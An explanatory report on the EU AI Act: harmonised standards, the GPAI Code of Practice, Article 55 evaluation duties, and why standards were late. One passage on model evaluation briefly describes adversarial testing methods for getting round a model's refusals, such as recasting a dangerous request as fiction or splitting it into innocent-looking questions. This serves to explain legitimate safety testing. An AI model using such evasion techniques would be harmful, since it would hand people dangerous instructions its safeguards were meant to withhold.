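# Harmonised standards and state-of-the-art model evaluation in the EU AI Act

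## What does the AI Act use standards for, and what does it use model evaluation for?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties fall on providers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it.

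The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI software alone. Its detailed rules apply to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Many of these rules are broad. The provider of a recruitment program must give it an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider of a very powerful language model must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Neither phrase specifies which test to run or what result is good enough. The EU relies on technical standards to supply that detail for high-risk systems. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and a code of practice describes how.

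### High-risk AI systems

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or to be such a product itself. Annex I covers products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, and the system is high-risk only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The second is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of the second.

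The CV-sorting software reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the software is high-risk unless an exception applies. Article 6 has exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exceptions never cover a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to judge things such as their likely performance at work. It is hard to rank candidates without profiling them. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system.

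### General-purpose AI models and systemic risk

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations.

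As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some models that meet these criteria may not count as general-purpose, and some that don't meet them may. A company can place a model on the market by offering it for download, providing it through an online interface, or building it into a product.

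Both sets of rules can apply to the same piece of software. If the recruitment program runs on another company's language model, the recruitment firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the other company is the provider of the model. The model provider must document the model's capabilities and limits for firms that build on it. The recruitment firm does not normally become the provider of a new model if it fine-tunes the existing one (trains it further on its own data). Under the Commission's interpretation, it does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

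Providers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk have further duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classing a model as general-purpose.

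A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses that threshold or will foreseeably cross it. It may argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying from then on; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

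The Act uses computation as a proxy for a model's capability. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls it "one of the relevant approximations" at the time the law entered into force, and acknowledges that a model's full abilities may become clearer only once people use it. The count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Because better algorithms and hardware change what a given amount of computation can achieve, the Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks to it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

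### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

The rules for high-risk systems follow a method the EU has long used for products. The legislator sets essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve in terms general enough to last. Technical standards then describe how to achieve it. For example, the law requires that a toy for very young children have no parts small enough to swallow. Under the standard, a part fails if it fits inside a small cylinder. An engineer can apply this test without interpreting the law.

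In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission treats Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act as the essential requirements. They cover:

- risk management
- the quality of training and test data
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- information for the organisations that use the system
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Some of these concern the provider's working methods more than the finished software. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life, with regular review. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. The CE marking, also found on toys and kettles, then indicates that the system meets them. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the legal definitions of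 both terms in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body drafts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the main bodies are CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation, they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it can give a provider a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

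CEN and CENELEC are private-law bodies, so much of what the Act means in practice is decided outside the EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, questioned the Commission about this arrangement. It pointed out that harmonised standards had dealt primarily with product safety and would now explicitly address fundamental rights for the first time. The European Commission (2025) replied that it is not responsible for what the two bodies produce or how they produce it, and that its power is to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them.

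The concern has some force. Deciding how much difference between groups of job applicants makes a CV-sorting program discriminatory is partly a question of values, unlike the physical fact of whether a part fits into a cylinder. But the program, like the toy, has a known purpose. Its provider states what it is for, so a tester can check how well and how fairly it does that job.

### Model evaluation

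Users may ask a general-purpose model to translate a letter, write software or explain how a virus spreads, and its provider cannot list every use in advance. To learn about the risks, someone has to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it may have. This work is called model evaluation, and it takes several forms. A company might use it to find out whether its model could help a person without scientific training grow a dangerous virus.

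A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here it might be 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, on which the company compares the model's score with that of trained virologists. A computer can run the benchmark quickly and repeat it for every new version of the model. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could put it to use.

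In adversarial testing, testers look for ways around a model's safeguards. If the model refuses a request for dangerous instructions, a tester might recast the request as dialogue for a novel, split it into innocent-looking questions, or use a program to generate thousands of variants, and then record which attempts succeed. A successful attempt proves that the safeguards have a weakness, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because a more skilled or patient attacker might still get through.

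In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much a model helps people do a task. They might randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model and internet access and the other only internet access, and set both a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one. If 30 in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. This method comes closest to answering the company's question, but it is slow and needs many participants, and results on the harmless task may not reliably predict results on the dangerous one.

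Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Recital 114 adds that evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testing may be internal or independent. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, oversees these duties.

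The European Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. Without such a standard, providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security Chapter describes how to meet their duties under Article 55. They may instead show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

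### The wording of Article 55(1)(a)

Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The requirement that protocols and tools be standardised is in tension with the requirement that they reflect the state of the art.

A standardised method is one that people have agreed on, written down and apply in the same way. This makes different companies' results comparable and lets a regulator check whether a company did what it should have done. Both uses require the method to stay the same for a while. But a method that reflects the state of the art has to change whenever research advances, and AI research advances quickly.

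The 500-question benchmark shows how standardisation and state-of-the-art evaluation conflict. If every provider uses the same questions in the same way, the AI Office can compare models with each other and over time. But once the best models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the score no longer distinguishes a capable model from a much more capable one. The questions may also leak into training data, so that a model recalls answers it couldn't work out. A harder, secret set of questions would be more informative, but its scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

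The severity of the conflict depends partly on how the wording is read. "Standardised" may describe only the protocols or the tools as well, and "reflecting the state of the art" may describe only the tools or both. The European Commission paraphrases the duty as "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". On that reading, a stable procedure for planning, running and documenting a test could be used with tools that change every few months.

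This is a sensible way to read the sentence, but many of the factors that determine a result are hard to classify as either protocol or tools. Examples are how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software it may use and how much effort the testers put into getting its best performance. If all of these belong to the protocol, it too will go out of date, but if they belong to the tools, too little may be standardised to make results comparable. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

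### Dates of application

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but those for high-risk systems do not yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, in part because the standards were late. The dates below come from that regulation, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models.

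| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including evaluation of systemic-risk models. Models already on the market before this date have until 2 August 2027. |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines. Most other rules of the Act also apply, but not those for high-risk systems. |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems under Annex III (sensitive uses such as recruitment). |
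| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems under Annex I (regulated products such as medical devices). |

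## What does following a standard or the Code prove in law?

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may also use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it creates no such presumption. No harmonised standard yet covers the duties of providers of systemic-risk models, so they cannot choose between the two.

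### From request to presumption

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity arises only at the last step of a process that the European Commission describes in its FAQ on standardisation.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states have seats, and other interested parties.
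2. CEN and CENELEC draft the standard in JTC 21. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not write the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, and the Commission reviews whether its content reflects the Act.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

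The presumption arises only at step 4, when the Commission cites the standard. The European Parliament's research service reports that CEN and CENELEC published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, which was step 3. Until the Commission cites it, a provider can use the standard as good engineering advice and as evidence of care, but no authority has to presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act.

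Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on data quality, and the firm selling the CV-sorting program has followed it. A national authority suspects that the training data contain too few older applicants. The firm would otherwise have to show that its data meet Article 10, the Act's requirement on data, but because it followed the standard, the authority has to show that they don't. The authority might find that the firm skipped a step, in which case the firm has no presumption for that part of the standard. If the firm followed every step correctly, the authority needs evidence that the data still don't meet Article 10.

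The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on data quality does not help the firm prove that its human oversight is adequate. A firm that follows part of a standard gets the presumption only for that part. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant who sues under anti-discrimination law does not have to rebut it.

Read literally, Article 40(1) grants no presumption of conformity for quality management systems, the main subject of the only standard published so far, which appeared in October. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers "Section 2" of the relevant chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, outside that section. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the position less clear. It requires the Commission to request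 standards that help providers comply jointly with the AI Act and with product laws, and it refers to a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 together. The legislators seem to have assumed that the presumption could cover Article 17, but they did not change Article 40(1). A court could read the two provisions together, though the wording does not require it to.

### Standards for general-purpose models

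Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models. If the provider of a systemic-risk model followed a cited standard on model evaluation, it would be presumed to meet Article 55(1)(a), to the extent that the standard covers that duty. The Commission must request standards for all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay". It must request standards for general-purpose models "as applicable", which appears to leave it more discretion, and it has not yet done so.

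The Omnibus did not remove the duty to request standards for general-purpose models, which is in the old Article 40(2). The adopted regulation states that the new paragraph on joint compliance "is added", and the legal website ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* accordingly prints the old and new paragraphs together. The drafting has caused some doubt, however, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act notes that the new paragraph might replace all or part of the old one.

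### Who assesses a high-risk system

For some high-risk systems, standards also determine who can check the system before it goes on sale. These include biometric systems, the first group in Annex III, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Under Article 43, a provider of such software that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may assess the system itself, which the Act calls internal control, or ask a notified body, an outside assessor designated for this work, to examine its quality management and technical documentation.

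The provider loses this choice and must use the notified body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available
- it has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it
- common specifications exist, but it has not applied them
- the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment concerns only the restricted part

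These rules apply from 2 December 2027. If the Commission has neither cited standards nor adopted common specifications for biometric systems by then, a provider will need an outside assessment to launch one, however good its own testing is.

The CV-sorting firm, by contrast, would assess itself whether or not a standard exists, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for every other use in Annex III. A cited standard would make that self-assessment easier to defend. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

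Many Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If any of those requirements is covered by neither, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment.

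### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications. *Article 41*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out two conditions for this that must both be met. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption as one that follows a cited standard.

The Commission must already have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, delivered something that does not comply with the request, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected "within a reasonable period". The Commission must then consult an advisory forum and put its draft to a committee of member-state representatives.

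For high-risk systems, the missed deadlines satisfy the condition that a request for standards has failed. The condition that no standards are expected within a reasonable period is harder to satisfy while JTC 21 is still producing them, and the Act does not define a reasonable period. For general-purpose models, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications at present, because it would first have to request standards from CEN and CENELEC and that request would have to fail.

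Providers have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards. A provider may ignore a harmonised standard without giving a reason, as long as it can show that it meets the law. If it departs from common specifications, it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

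### The legal effect of the Code

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they meet their duties under that article. Article 53(4) sets the same rule for the duties of all general-purpose model providers, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Both articles allow this "until a harmonised standard is published". The Omnibus changed neither provision.

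A code needs an official assessment before providers can safely rely on it. Article 56(6) used to have the AI Office and the AI Board do this. Under the amended version, the Commission assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The present Code was assessed under the old rules. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Board agreed.

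Under that opinion, carrying out the Code's measures is an adequate way for a provider to show compliance, but whether a given provider has carried them out is a separate question of fact. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) promises signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. It may also count their adherence in their favour if it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers, so signing only the copyright chapter does not help with Article 55.

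The phrase "until a harmonised standard is published" leaves two questions open. "Published" could mean publication by CEN and CENELEC or citation in the Official Journal. If it means the former, providers could lose the right to rely on the Code months before the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The Act also does not specify what happens if a standard covers only some of the duties, for instance evaluation but not cybersecurity. The sensible reading is that providers could keep using the Code for the rest. Article 56(8) gives this some support because it directs the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes as standards emerge, which implies that codes and standards can coexist.

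Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure adopted under an existing law) and give it "general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act never defined. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), repealed this power. According to its recital 41, codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still describe the power and are out of date on this point.

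Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has been repealed. Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which answers the worry that no code now qualifies. The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but evidently means Article 55(2).

Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules for general-purpose models if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Unlike the Code, these rules would apply to all providers, not only signatories. The Code was ready in time, but the Commission must keep monitoring how well it achieves its objectives, and the wording of the article seems to allow common rules if a later assessment is unfavourable.

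### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

According to both the European Commission's guidelines and the European Parliament's research service, adhering to a code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. When the Code came out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) said the opposite. It called the Code's "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, and said that EU regulators would assume that adherence demonstrates compliance.

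The legal text supports the EU institutions. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". Article 40 gives the presumption to standards and Article 41 gives it to common specifications, but no article gives it to codes. Recital 41 of the Omnibus now states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding in itself, but this one agrees with the plain meaning of articles that have not changed since 2024, so CSET's description was already wrong in 2025.

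Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, and Article 42 contains some narrower presumptions, so the Commission's FAQ slightly overstates the point when it calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". For example, the Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the corresponding part of the data requirement if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where people will use it. None of these provisions helps a signatory of the Code.

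CSET describes practice more accurately. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so it would struggle to argue that a company which carried out every measure in full had still broken Article 55. The difference between a standard and the Code matters when the facts are in doubt. Suppose a company tested whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the AI Office suspects that the testers did too little to bring out the model's abilities. If a cited standard specified how much effort was enough and the company had met it, the AI Office would have to prove that the evaluation still fell short of the law. Under the Code, the company has to show that its effort was sufficient.

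### Three providers of systemic-risk models

Three companies are each about to release a systemic-risk model in the EU. All three have the same duties under Article 55, but they plan to prove compliance in different ways.

Company A hopes to follow a harmonised standard, but none exists for its model. The quality management standard of October 2026 is for providers of high-risk AI systems, and following it would not create a presumption that Company A's model evaluation complies with the Act. Company A could adopt an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. The Commission's guidelines allow the AI Office to take relevant technical standards into account, so adopting one might count as evidence of good processes. But it would not prove that the company tests well for dangerous capabilities. For now, Company A has to sign the Code or prove its compliance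 in its own way.

Company B signs the Code, including the Safety and Security Chapter. Its signature alone proves very little, so it also has to carry out the chapter's measures and keep records that show the AI Office it has done so. If the AI Office asks about the virus evaluation, Company B can show how it followed the relevant measure. It does not have to argue from first principles that this kind of evaluation satisfies Article 55, because the Commission has already accepted the Code as an adequate means of compliance.

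Company C uses its own method, as the law allows, but under Article 55(2) it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the guidelines, it should report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil each duty, for example through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. If Company C replaced one of the Code's evaluations with a study of its own design, it would have to explain why the study provides enough information about the risk to satisfy Article 55. Meta had said by July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had expressed support, according to CSET.

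According to the guidelines, companies outside the Code, such as Company C, may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. They may have to give more detail about changes to a model after its release. Company C may still have to compare its own work with the Code, but the guidelines do not make the Code binding on it, and a gap between the two is not in itself a breach of the Act.

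## Why were the harmonised standards late, and what did the delay change?

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first, on quality management, in July 2026. The others were still drafts in October 2026, and by then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules.

### How CEN and CENELEC make a standard

Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint these experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and civil society. The European Commission described this arrangement in February 2026 in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Four EU-funded organisations also take part: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers,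 ECOS for environmental groups and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body, and then normally to a formal vote. Only the members of CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies, can vote. A company that makes AI systems cannot vote, but it can send experts to help write the text and try to persuade its national body to support its position.

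CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. AI Office staff assess the standard and can call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether the tests are reproducible, and whether the requirements concern the product and not the manufacturer's competence or resources. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

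### Missed deadlines and the first standard

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request to match the Act as adopted and set a new deadline. The European Parliament's research service says the new deadline was August 2025 and that the standards bodies missed it too. JTC 21's slides, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. EN 18286 is the only standard that would have met the later date.

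EN 18286 describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, meaning the internal procedures that ensure its systems comply with the Act. The standard applies to every sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

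The Commission has also cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, it did so through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The Parliament's research service gives October as the month of publication, but that is evidently when the standard was cited. Providers can therefore already claim a presumption of conformity from EN 18286 if Article 40(1) extends to quality management, which is in doubt. The Commission seems to think it does, since it requested a standard on Article 17 and then cited it.

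The other main standards on JTC 21's list cover risk management, cybersecurity, and frameworks for trustworthy AI and conformity assessment. More specialised ones deal with datasets, bias and computer vision. In October 2026 all of these were still under development. The firm that sells the CV-sorting program could follow a cited standard when it organised its quality procedures, but not when it checked its training data or measured the program's accuracy.

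### Why the work took so long

The original timetable was unrealistic. The Commission sent its first request 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the experts began by writing standards for a bill that was still changing. Once the final text was published, they had nine months until the April 2025 deadline. For EN 18286, the public enquiry was due to open in late 2025 and adoption came in July 2026, so the closing stages alone took more than half a year. CEN and CENELEC had accepted the request, but the Commission was also responsible for the delay, because it didn't update the request until eleven months after the Act's publication, when the first deadline had already passed.

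CEN and CENELEC also had no suitable existing standard to adopt. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the final Act. The European Commission ruled it out for Article 17 because the two texts differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards broadly define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a recruitment firm could manage the risks to its sales targets well and still treat applicants unfairly.

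The size of JTC 21 made agreement slower. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In the blog post *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has witnessed. According to JTC 21's slides, many of the experts were new to writing standards, the work was technically complex, and reaching consensus took time.

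The Commission's own review supports JTC 21's account of the difficulty, although JTC 21 has an interest in attributing its lateness to a concern for quality. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Such basic problems two months before the deadline suggest that the drafts were far from ready.

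There were also disputes. Smith reports "heated debates" over working methods, participation rules and governance, but does not estimate how much time they cost.

The timetable is enough to explain why CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, but not why most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, more than two years after the Act became final. A better explanation for the longer delay is that the subject was new and a very large group had to agree. That would also help explain why EN 18286, the quality management standard, came first, since standards bodies have written such standards for decades but have much less experience of defining an unbiased dataset.

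### The shortened procedure of October 2025

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on at their meeting of 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a standard was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

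One objection to drafting in a small group is that it gives a few people control over texts that hundreds were supposed to write together. An expert who disagrees with the group can comment at the end, when the structure is settled and time is short. Organisations with few staff, such as consumer groups, are more likely to comment than to draft.

A second objection is that, if there is no formal vote, CEN and CENELEC will deal with comments from the public enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose an equality body points out that a draft standard on bias would let a CV-sorting program pass even though it rejects far too many older applicants. CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft anyway and correct it later. If the Commission cited that first version, providers could rely on the flawed test until it was corrected.

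CEN-CENELEC reply that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that they consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations first. They stress that every draft still goes to the working groups and then to an enquiry open to everyone. They promise that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication.

The reply answers the first objection better than the second. Someone has to write the draft, and the national bodies can still stop a bad one, because CEN and CENELEC may skip the vote only after a positive enquiry. But a promise to correct a standard later is worth less when the standard has legal effects in the meantime. The main safeguard is that the Commission can refuse to cite a flawed text, or cite it with a restriction. The case for skipping the vote has also weakened since October 2025, when the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The first of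 them now apply from December 2027, which gives CEN and CENELEC more time.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 19 November 2025, about a month after the boards' decision. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July. Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is before either institution's decision. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

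The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for Annex I products from August 2028, a year later than planned. The postponement covers the classification of systems as high-risk, the essential requirements and the duties of providers and users. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

The standards could well be late again, because the Omnibus also gives the standards bodies more work. According to recital 21, the further standards on joint compliance with the AI Act and product law should build on the cited AI Act standards, and only one AI Act standard has been cited so far.

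The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of providers of general-purpose models or the start of enforcement in August 2026. These providers also lacked a harmonised standard, but they had the Code, while providers of high-risk systems had neither a cited standard nor finished guidance. A company with a systemic-risk model must therefore already evaluate it, but a recruitment firm that builds a CV-sorting program on that model has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements.

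### Was it right to postpone the rules?

According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, legislators postponed the rules because the standards, common specifications, guidance and national supervisory authorities were all late. It says that applying the rules on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date justified. In 2026, a small firm might have paid to follow its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy, then paid again a year later to follow a standard. The recital also warns that, without standards, common specifications and guidance, authorities in different member states might interpret the rules differently.

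One argument against postponement is that the Act never made its requirements depend on standards. A provider can read Article 10, check its data and document the checks without one. Job applicants lose 16 months of protection because standards that were supposed to be voluntary are missing. Postponement may also weaken the incentive to meet the next deadline, and it penalises firms that prepared on time, since their competitors can now wait.

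The Commission could also have filled part of the gap with common specifications. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance. It was waiting to see whether JTC 21 would deliver the standards. That choice was defensible, but recital 40 attributes the delay partly to the lack of common specifications, which the Commission had itself decided not to write.

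Some effects will outlast the delay. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A CV-sorting program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Many providers may lose the exemption quickly because software changes often, but they also have a reason to argue that each update is minor. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

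The argument for postponement is strongest for some regulated products and for biometric systems, whose providers would have needed an outside assessment if no standards existed. It is weaker for recruitment software and most other uses in Annex III, where the provider assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. The legislators could have set different dates, but they chose a single date for all of Annex III. This is simpler, but it delays some rules more than the missing standards required.

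### Secrecy and industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of rules that affect fundamental rights, and that the public cannot find out who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

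The standard-setting process is hard for outsiders to observe. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies. Their code of conduct tells experts not to reveal who else attended a meeting, or whom those people work for, without consent. On the platform JTC 21 uses, even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for minutes and affiliations under the EU's law on access to documents, the Commission said it did not hold them.

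This makes it difficult to tell whether industry dominates. The European Commission points to a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. But "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted consultants to disclose those clients. A head count also reveals little about who writes the text, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, which a charity usually cannot do.

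The EU pays for some of the standards work of groups that represent consumers and workers. On average, the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC receives €366,000, for standards in all fields, not only AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). These groups have some influence, but the Commission concedes that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for them to take part.

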